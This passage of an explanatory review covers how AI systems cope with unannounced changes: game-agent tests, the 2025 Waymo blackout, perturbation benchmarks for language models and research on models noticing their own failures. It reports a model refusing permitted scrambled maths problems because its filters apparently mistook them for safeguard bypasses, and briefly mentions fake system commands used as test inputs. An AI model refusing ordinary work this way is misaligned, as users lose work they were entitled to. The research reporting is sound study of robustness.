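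The win rates also depend on the opponents. After medium attribute changes, the agent won 94.4% of its games, 18 points more than on the standard board. The change may have hurt the three simple programs it played against more than it hurt the agent, so a high win rate doesn't prove that the agent adapted well. The samples were probably small too, with only about 20 to 30 trials of each kind, judging from the detection percentages.

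Anderson and colleagues had recommended that a system monitor its own performance. This agent monitored its environment instead, which was practical because Monopoly has only 40 squares and a short list of prices and rules.

### Angry Birds with gravity reversed

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested agents in a research copy of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player destroys pigs by shooting birds from a slingshot. It combined one novelty from each of the eight novelty levels with five kinds of physical task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. Each altered game level required a different solution from the normal one it replaced, which made it harder for an agent to succeed by carrying on as before.

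The programs played up to 40 normal levels and then 40 altered ones in each trial. Forty-seven volunteers, none of them experienced players, played up to four normal levels and four altered ones. The table gives the share of levels passed in the second half of the altered series. The fixed learner used a neural-network version of Q-learning and did not change its policy during the trial. The adaptive learner was the same program with an added component for learning after a change.

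| Level | Change | People | Fixed learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 85% | 6% | 73% |
| Actions | An existing updraught gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 56% |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
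| Environments | Gravity pulls upwards | 92% | 0% | 1% |
| Goals | The updraught pushes objects down instead | 78% | 7% | 45% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird is gone | 76% | 27% | 21% |

The adaptive component helped a great deal with five of the eight changes. With magnetic objects, its learner passed more levels than people did, although it had ten times as many altered levels to practise on.

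The experimenters told both learners when the change came, so neither had to detect it. Yet all 11 programs in the study scored zero after the slingshot moved. When gravity pulled upwards, the best score was 3%, from a program that shot at random. Gamage and colleagues explain that adapting to these two changes required adjusting the software that planned the birds' flight, which came with the test and assumed normal conditions. The adaptive programs kept using it as it was, and detecting a change is of little use if a system can't alter the part that needs adjusting.

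Four of the programs, including the random one, had to detect changes themselves. They monitored how often they passed a level, a simple version of the note stage in the metacognitive loop. The best of them, Datalab, correctly detected the change in about 45% of trials, after about eight altered levels on average. People detected it in 96%, nearly always on the first altered level. A program called Pig Shooter detected it in only about 15%. It always shot straight at the pigs and usually got the same result before and after the change, so its pass rate changed little.

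People sometimes adapted without noticing a change too. When the updraught got stronger in the simplest task, those who reported a change did no better than those who didn't, probably because they only had to adjust their aim slightly. In a few other combinations of task and change, people who took longer to detect the change did worse.

SAIL-ON kept its novelties secret, but people still designed them, and the worlds were small. The teams building agents also knew that a change would come and that it would persist. Outside a game, several things may change at once, and some may change back before an agent has finished adapting.

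*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) applied the approach to a simulated military mission and added partial credit for aborting. An agent gets one point if it detects and characterises the novelty and completes the mission, half a point if it understands the novelty only well enough to abort, and nothing if the mission fails. Partial credit is reasonable when stopping does little harm, but a vehicle that stops on a public road can itself become a hazard.

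### When hundreds of taxis needed help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

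Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the area without power. For the first few hours they had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests to staff rose far above normal, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to their depots.

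The company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops with other causes, such as traffic jams. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the figure is a count of stops, and one car can stop several times.

A resident quoted by Fortune (2025) described five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

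Each car was following a sensible rule, to request help when uncertain, which Haidarian and colleagues had listed among their general responses. The rule works well when cars run into trouble at different times, because a small team can then serve a large fleet. But a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request help at the same time. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

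Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If a blackout raises requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will wait 15 minutes. Waiting cars don't send new requests, which limits the queue, but they may be blocking an intersection. The resulting traffic can hold up other cars and lead to more requests.

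An event that makes a robotaxi need remote help can also cut it off from that help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. A car without a connection can't reach remote staff. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

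A request for help needs a time limit and a second fallback. ALFRED, the Maryland group's dialogue system, repeated an unanswered question and eventually stopped expecting an answer. Waymo's filing describes cars that wait until staff respond. A car could instead pull out of traffic after a minute or two, if there is room. Driving on without confirmation would clear the road faster but remove the staff check when the software's confidence is low.

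Monitoring each car separately would not have exposed the problem early, because a single request about a dark traffic signal is routine and only the total number of requests was unusual. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests across its fleet.

Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" about dark traffic lights. This should shorten the queue considerably, but it relies more on the cars' judgement. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence about that judgement, though Waymo does not say how many of them its staff had confirmed.

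Waymo also told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added. A state law that took effect in July requires companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds. In June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective response from the hotline, making five calls totalling 38 minutes during another emergency.

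People diagnosed the failure and designed these repairs, which are specific to blackouts. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets there during a storm, and the company paused its service in the city again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped in either case, so neither event tested the blackout repair. Both show that many cars can still fail together for a shared reason.

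Regulators have so far relied mainly on written procedures. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August, after the regulator's staff asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. The staff ruled that the objection was outside their review because another state agency oversees whether the cars can drive safely.

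San Francisco's agencies wanted emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, tested in tabletop exercises and, where a city requests it, on the road. An exercise could include a surge of simulated requests for help at an hour the remote staff did not expect. This would apply SAIL-ON's main idea, the unannounced change, to the people and software supporting the cars, and would measure how long a car waits when hundreds of others also need help.

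## Language models tested on altered problems, 2023 to 2026

Language models constantly face unannounced changes because people can phrase the same request in many ways. To measure the effect of such changes, researchers take problems a model can solve, alter them, and compare its accuracy before and after. Many use school mathematics, where each problem has one right answer that a program can check.

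The table shows a problem from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, with four alterations. The contradictory note comes from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), and the other three are illustrations.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. What do they weigh together? | 623 |
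| New names | Priya weighs 125 pounds, and Tom weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. What do they weigh together? | 623 |
| New numbers | Grace weighs 130 pounds, and Alex weighs 5 pounds less than three times as much. What do they weigh together? | 515 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus "Alex's dog weighs 40 pounds." | 623 |
| Contradictory note | The original, plus a note that the dataset records Alex's weight as 497 pounds | 623, unless the note overrides the calculation |

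A fall in accuracy is a sign of brittleness only if the altered problem is about as hard as the original and still has a clear right answer. Much of the dispute about these tests is over whether the altered problems meet both conditions.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 variants of each. It tested 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and many open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every prompt included eight solved examples.

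Most models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The largest drops in accuracy, up to 65%, came from a separate test that added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. GSM-IC, a 2023 benchmark, had already shown that irrelevant sentences could distract models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were trying to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

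Chance may explain part of the difference between originals and variants. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 points, so a score of 84 on the originals and an average of 80 on the variants would not be unusual. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was on the high side of the scores on the variants, which seems unlikely to be luck. But all 25 models took the same 100 original problems, so if those were slightly easier than the variants, most of the models would score higher on them.

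The originals do seem to have been slightly easier. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers. The study retested 20 of the open models using a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight showed a significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant after the analysis allowed for the larger numbers. The other models may still have been affected, because a test with only 100 originals can miss a drop of a few points.

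Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, where the original drops were largest. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, wrote new clauses of this kind because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released theirs. They also wrote harmless clauses for comparison. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model larger than any in the 2024 test, scored as follows:

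| Added clause | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Harmless, without digits | 94.1% |
| Harmless, with the same numbers as the distracting clause | 89.8% |
| Distracting | 78.0% |

Extra length did almost no harm. Of the 17 points lost to the distracting clause, about 5 can be attributed to the stray numbers and 12 to the clause's apparent relevance. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 85.9% to 55.6%.

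### How later models do

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) produced 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 original problems, in up to five degrees of severity. The first row of the table gives ordinary accuracy, and the other rows give more weight to more severe alterations.

| Alteration | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
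|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Rewording, typing errors, layout changes and irrelevant text lowered the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, very little. Conflicting instructions, ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake system command, lowered every model's score.

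Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer. When essential information was missing, the models refused or pointed this out at least 92% of the time. When the problem contained an impossible premise, three of them refused or objected only 7% or 8% of the time, and otherwise usually worked through the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4 mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, refused or objected 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a final number in a fixed format, which may have discouraged objections, though the models still objected when information was missing.

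#### Scrambled competition problems

School problems are now too easy to separate the strongest models, so *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) used the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. It altered the text of the 2024 and 2025 problems in 13 reversible ways, such as writing every word backwards or alternating the words of two problems. The prompt explained how to decode the text where necessary.

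Among the closed models, accuracy fell on average by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Among the open models, it fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude's much larger drop than the other closed models to refusals, because it declined most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its safeguards. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

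Few people would call all these changes minor. In one version, the text runs down the first column of a grid, up the second, and so on. A person would probably need a pencil to read it, and a model must decode it before starting the mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. The benchmark also cut off answers after 32,000 tokens (word fragments that models read and write) and counted unfinished answers as wrong. A model could fail if it decoded the text correctly but used too many tokens doing so.

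*Magenta* (2026) includes a milder test on the 2026 AIME problems. Another model paraphrased each problem without changing its quantities or its answer. K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and a much smaller model in the same family fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so these drops amount to one and three problems.

#### Flaws introduced during a scientific task

A user may also introduce an error halfway through a conversation. Lyu, Ma and colleagues tested this in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026). They turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. Eight models attempted each task with and without a single flaw, such as a false premise, altered data or a suggestion to use the wrong method.

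The newest models in the test included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A false premise changed their ranking:

| Model | Accuracy without the flaw | Accuracy with a false premise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4% | 65.4% | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 72.2% | 16.9 |

GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the clean tasks but 8 points lower when the task contained a false premise, so a better score on clean problems can come with a larger drop on altered ones. However, GPT-5.6 lost slightly less than GPT-5.5 when the flaw was misplaced certainty or an appeal to authority.

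The kind of flaw affected scores more than the choice of model did. On average, misleading reasoning lowered the eight models' scores by 51 points, while changes to terms, units, symbols or stated conditions lowered them by 9. Flawed evidence lowered scores by 22 points, but the share of turns in which a model completed its subtask fell by only about 1 point. A monitor that checked only for forward progress, as Anderson and Perlis proposed for the vehicle at the fence, would have missed most of these failures.

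An answer counted only if a person and an automatic marker both accepted it and its reasoning. The correct answer was always the one to the original problem, so a model that accepted altered data and calculated correctly from them got no credit. A careful scientist might make the same mistake if nothing else in the conversation contradicted the new figures. Claude Opus 5 was both one of the models tested and the automatic marker, although Lyu and colleagues concealed which model had produced each answer.

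#### When the right answer changes

Most of these tests check whether a model keeps its answer when it should, but *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* checks whether it changes its answer when new facts require it. In one scenario, a suspicious process is running on a file server. Waiting is normally the cautious choice, but it becomes the harmful one when an update reveals that the process is encrypting the files.

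When a model had first chosen the right action, it kept that action after the update 32.4% of the time on safety questions and 15.1% of the time on everyday commonsense questions. All twelve models had a higher rate on the safety questions. They were therefore too slow to change their safety decisions. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but a gap of about 12 points remained when the researchers compared four models on 73 pairs of scenarios matched for format and approximate length.

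The failures seldom came from an inability to predict the consequences. When the researchers asked three of the models what the old action would now lead to, the models correctly predicted the harm in 85% of the failures. Uncertainty about the update may have contributed. When the prompt described the update as unverified, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the old action 78.1% of the time, compared with 17.2% in the standard test. Some of that caution is reasonable, since an unverified report is a weaker reason to act.

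### What causes the failures

If a model has memorised solutions, it should do better on familiar problems than on new ones of equal difficulty. To test for memorisation in the eight models with significant drops in score, Długosz and colleagues changed the style of the solved examples in the prompt. With Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so the likely cause was difficulty with larger numbers. With Gemma 2B, it disappeared when the examples began by listing the known quantities, which suggests that the model had been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

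Another possible cause is that models receive text as tokens, which often cover several letters. Separating the letters of a word replaces a familiar token with a string of unfamiliar ones. In Golikov and colleagues' test, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored zero when the letters of two problems alternated. All the models did fairly well when the prompt replaced whole words and explained the replacements. These results fit the token explanation, but it cannot explain why an irrelevant clause in ordinary English lowers scores.

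#### Tracing a distracting clause

Qu and Gomes investigated where in Llama 3.3 70B such a clause causes errors. The model processes text in 80 layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. They chose problems that the model solved with a harmless clause but got wrong with a distracting one. They then ran the distracting version and replaced the numbers for the problem's text with those from the harmless version, one layer at a time.

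Replacement at any layer up to the 22nd restored the model's confidence in the right answer, but by the 36th layer it made little difference. Other experiments suggested that in these middle layers the model selects the operations the problem requires, before it fills in the numbers and calculates. The clause therefore seems to make the model select the wrong operations, while its reading and arithmetic remain sound.

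Within these layers, Qu and Gomes identified 134 *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another, whose response to the clause tended to make the model less likely to use it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doubling the output of a similar number of random heads from other layers corrected 19%. The choice of heads therefore accounts for roughly 32 percentage points. When the researchers switched off these heads together with 163 that made the model more likely to use the clause, accuracy on ordinary problems the model had previously solved fell to 2%, so the model also needs the heads affected by the clause for its normal work.

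These results are evidence against the simplest version of the memorisation theory. The model has an orderly procedure for solving word problems, but misleading input easily causes errors at one stage.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, found no such common pattern when they changed names and number formats, such as writing "5 dollars" for "$5". They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 677 pairs of problems. The models solved the original but not the altered version in 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs. Those figures overstate the fall in accuracy, because they leave out answers that went from wrong to right.

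Replacing internal numbers at a single layer could correct 43 of 60 failures in Llama 3 8B, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral 7B and none in Qwen2.5 7B. Models of similar size can therefore fail on the same kind of alteration for different internal reasons, and a repair that works on one may not work on another.

#### Contradictions in the problem

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, November 2026) studied which correct answers to olympiad problems survive a change to the problem. Rewording, new names and typing errors rarely decided whether an answer survived. The most common decisive change was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so that the right response was to report that no solution existed. This finding is tentative because it rests on only seven problems.

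Whenever Ishraq and colleagues' data classified two models' answers to the same problem, the classifications matched. This suggests that some problems are easier to break than others, whichever model attempts them. The researchers could partly predict the outcome from an estimate of how long a model would reason about the original problem. Answers to easier problems were more likely to survive the alterations, but the relationship reversed on a different collection of problems.

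Errors are also hard to define when a problem contradicts itself. Given the note about Alex's recorded weight, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. According to *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, all three models detected the inconsistency. GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually treated the note as a correction to the data, while Claude usually recalculated from the relation in the problem. Neither choice is an arithmetic error, and the best response would probably be to point out the conflict and ask which figure to use.

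### New theorems and altered school problems

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs did not exist before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only reproduce solutions from their training data. Even if the proofs combine familiar steps, so do most human proofs, and doing this correctly on an unfamiliar problem is a large part of mathematical reasoning.

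Systems that succeed in this way can still be brittle. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the abilities of leading systems "jagged". The systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

The two kinds of test also measure success differently. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof in each attempt, and a proof checker rejects the failures. After 500 independent attempts, it has about a 99% chance of having found a proof (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A model that solves 95% of altered school problems has a much higher success rate on each attempt, but a user who asks once and has no checker gets a wrong answer one time in 20.

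Success on open problems shows what a system can do at its best, given enough attempts and a way to recognise a correct result. A perturbation test measures how often the system's first answer is right after a small change to the problem. Someone who uses a model to fill in a tax form depends mostly on the first answer being right despite such changes.

The 2024 results came mostly from small models, and many of the drops in performance they exposed had become slight in stronger models by 2026. The problems that remain in later tests mainly involve conflicting instructions, false premises and misleading suggestions. To handle these, a model must check whether its input is sound as well as reason from it, and well-posed mathematical problems hardly test that skill.

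### Longer reasoning, varied problems and proof checkers

The simplest remedy is to let a model write out its reasoning. In Qu and Gomes' tests, Llama 3.3 70B solved 24.1% of the plain problems when it had to answer at once and 95.0% when it worked step by step. Adding the distracting clause reduced the number of correct answers by 42% when the model answered at once and by 18% when it worked step by step.

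Longer reasoning does not reliably expose a false premise. Ishraq and colleagues gave two small reasoning models competition problems with added contradictions and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B reached the token limit in 79% of attempts. When the text of AIME problems ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B solved none of them despite writing an average of 27,000 tokens per problem.

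A longer chain of reasoning also has more steps that can go wrong. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution, sometimes with a planted flaw, and asked them to finish it. A false sum cut the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60% but affected larger models much less. Switching units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, was not an error, but it still lowered the accuracy of even medium-sized models by more than 5%. Redundant remarks did little harm.

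Even correct reasoning on earlier problems may interfere with later ones. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated, unaltered AIME problems in one reply and scored only the last. Accuracy fell in all five open models. In the models whose attention was measurable, 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems. The researchers propose that future models clear their working notes between subtasks, but they did not test such a design.

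Training on varied problems addresses the cause more directly. For example, including problems with spare numbers makes "use all the numbers" an unreliable shortcut. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the models they tested still struggled after seeing several solved examples with similar irrelevant information, and argued that further training on such variations would not fix the underlying weakness. The later results for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that they were too pessimistic about irrelevant text, although those results don't show whether training data, longer reasoning or some other improvement made the difference.

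Small, targeted repairs have achieved much less. Han and colleagues retrained a few layers of each model, and separately tried adding a correction to its internal numbers. The best repairs fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama 3 8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5 7B and 5.2% in Mistral 7B. Instructions can also help a little. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, telling seven models to work out the best option again from the current situation reduced the share of outdated safety decisions from 25.0% to 19.9%.

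*Magenta* connects a language model to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. With Lean, both K2-Horizon models solved all the 2026 AIME problems, original and paraphrased. Perfect scores on both versions necessarily mean no drop, but the result is encouraging for problems with a precise statement, because Lean rejects a faulty proof however the problem was worded.

Lean can't confirm, however, that the formal statement means what the user intended, or that its premises are true. Its logic is also explosive in Priest's sense, meaning that any statement follows from a contradiction. If a translation of Grace and Alex's problem recorded Alex's weight as both 498 and 497 pounds, Lean would accept a proof that the two weigh 623 pounds together and a proof that they weigh 622.

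## Whether language models notice and act on their own failures, 2022 to 2026

Lean can reject a faulty proof, but most of the work people give to language models has no such checker. A model that writes a report or operates a phone has to find its own mistakes or leave them for someone else. The metacognitive loop that Anderson and Perlis proposed must detect a failure and also change what the system does next.

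Since 2022, researchers have separately tested the abilities a model needs to notice and act on its own failures. They have measured whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it declines questions that have no answer, whether it finds errors in its own work, whether it can report its internal state, and whether it recognises that a plan has stalled. Models do fairly well on some of these tests, but in several of the newest, a model correctly described its own failure and carried on anyway.

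### Confidence and unanswerable questions

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own answers and asked whether each was true (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). They took the probability a model gave to "true" as its confidence, and found that large models were fairly well calibrated. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before trying it. Those predictions only partly carried over to new subjects, where they were less well calibrated. Confidence estimates can therefore be brittle too, and least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where users most need them.

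A monitor needs confidence estimates that separate failures from successes, as well as good calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the failures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut examined both properties in a 2025 paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* All the models they tested were overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

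AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models decline questions that lack a proper answer, for example because information is missing or a premise is false. The researchers tested 20 models on its 20 datasets. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models in Golsefid's tests objected much more often to missing information than to impossible premises.

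The scoring used in training may explain part of this. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal, a model with a 10% chance of being right still gains by guessing. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, guessing raises its expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%.

### Errors and internal states

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers and revise them if necessary (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*). GPT-4 first scored 95.5% on a sample of school mathematics problems. Its score fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after a second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the researchers let it revise only its wrong answers, its score rose to 97.5%. The model could therefore fix some of its errors but could not reliably tell which answers were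 wrong.

Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors in a model's own earlier text and in a user's message. The 14 models tested often corrected the user's error but not their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. The models could evidently find many of the errors, but their usual way of continuing a text did not lead them to check.

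Reports about internal states are harder to check, because researchers seldom have an independent record of what the right report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey addressed this by creating the internal state himself. He identified the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added that pattern while a model was processing something unrelated. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. This is good evidence that some introspection happens, but at that rate it would be a poor safeguard.

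### Plans that go in circles

An agent can recognise a stalled plan if it has a record of what it has already tried. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) gave models such a record and tested whether they used it. The model started at one Wikipedia page and had to reach another by following links, in at most 30 steps. At each step, it received the name of the target, a list of the pages it had visited and up to 50 links. In the hardest games, the shortest route was seven or eight links long.

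Gemini 3.1 did best, with 96% of the easy games and 29% of the hard ones. Ziomek and colleagues counted a loop whenever a model visited a page more than once:

| Model and difficulty | Games with a loop | Share of those games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, easy | 13% | 62% |
| Kimi K2, medium | 73% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medium | 73% | 17% |
| Gemini 3, hard | 86% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, hard | 92% | 12% |

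One passage of the paper gives Claude's recovery rate on hard games as 1%. That can't be right, because Claude solved 18% of them and avoided loops in only 8%, so it must have solved at least 10% after entering a loop.

The researchers also read the written reasoning from 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the games with loops, the model remarked that it was repeating itself, but it often kept alternating between the same pages until it ran out of steps. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 3 followed the link from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at steps 9 and 15, for much the same reasons each time. At step 26 it wrote that it was stuck around Athens, chose "Ephesus" instead, and later reached the target.

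Loops and failures may partly share a cause, since a hard game produces more of both. Going back is also sometimes the right response to a dead end. A model may also continue a loop because no other link looks better. The six-legged robot that recovered from a broken leg, by contrast, had thousands of other gaits to try.

Agents sometimes repeat themselves because they have lost the record of what they already did. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeated an earlier action and got exactly the same result. This became far more common when the software compressed the agent's history to fit the model's limited input. The researchers used examples from the agents' own runs to train them to avoid these loops, without needing anyone to supply correct answers. In a model with 8 billion weights, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. In a model with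 32 billion weights, the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. The software does this by saving matching copies of the agent's history and its working environment. It improved success rates over the systems it was compared with. It works only where software can restore the environment, so it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

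Exact repetition is also the easiest kind of stall to detect. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) warns that an agent that grades its own work can keep producing new analyses and self-checks, counting each one as progress. Anderson and Perlis's vehicle at the fence would have had a better measure of progress in its position, which did not depend on anything its software wrote.

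### A phone agent with a loop detector

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, built these ideas into Minitap, an agent that operates Android phones. Their first version used a single model for everything and succeeded in 41.7% of its runs on 90 tasks. Of its 105 failures, 20 came from repeating an unsuccessful action. Preventing all of these would have raised the success rate by at most 11 percentage points.

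The improved system divides the work among five roles, including planning, tracking subgoals and deciding on the next action. The model that makes the decisions receives a history of earlier decisions and results, and is told to review it and change strategy after repeated failures. Separate software looks for repeated actions, actions that leave the screen unchanged, and short cycles of screens. When it finds one, it adds a warning to the model's input. If it finds another before the agent reaches a new screen, it marks the subgoal as failed and forces a new plan.

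Favreau and colleagues then removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed:

| Version | Success on the 90 tasks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 79.4% |
| Without the loop detector | 80.0% |
| Without the final check that the goal was met | 76.1% |
| Without the division into roles | 53.3% |
| One model without any of the additions | 41.7% |

Removing the loop detector made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 6.1, so the test can't exclude a modest benefit. The detector raised an alarm in only 22 of 232 runs, so it had few chances to help. The researchers did not remove the history review on its own, so the review's separate contribution is unknown. The additions other than the division into roles raised a single agent's success by about 12 points, but the loop detector was inactive in that comparison.

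Most of the gain on these tasks therefore came from dividing up the work. On a second set of short, simple tasks, dividing the work brought no significant benefit, while the other additions raised success by 28 points.

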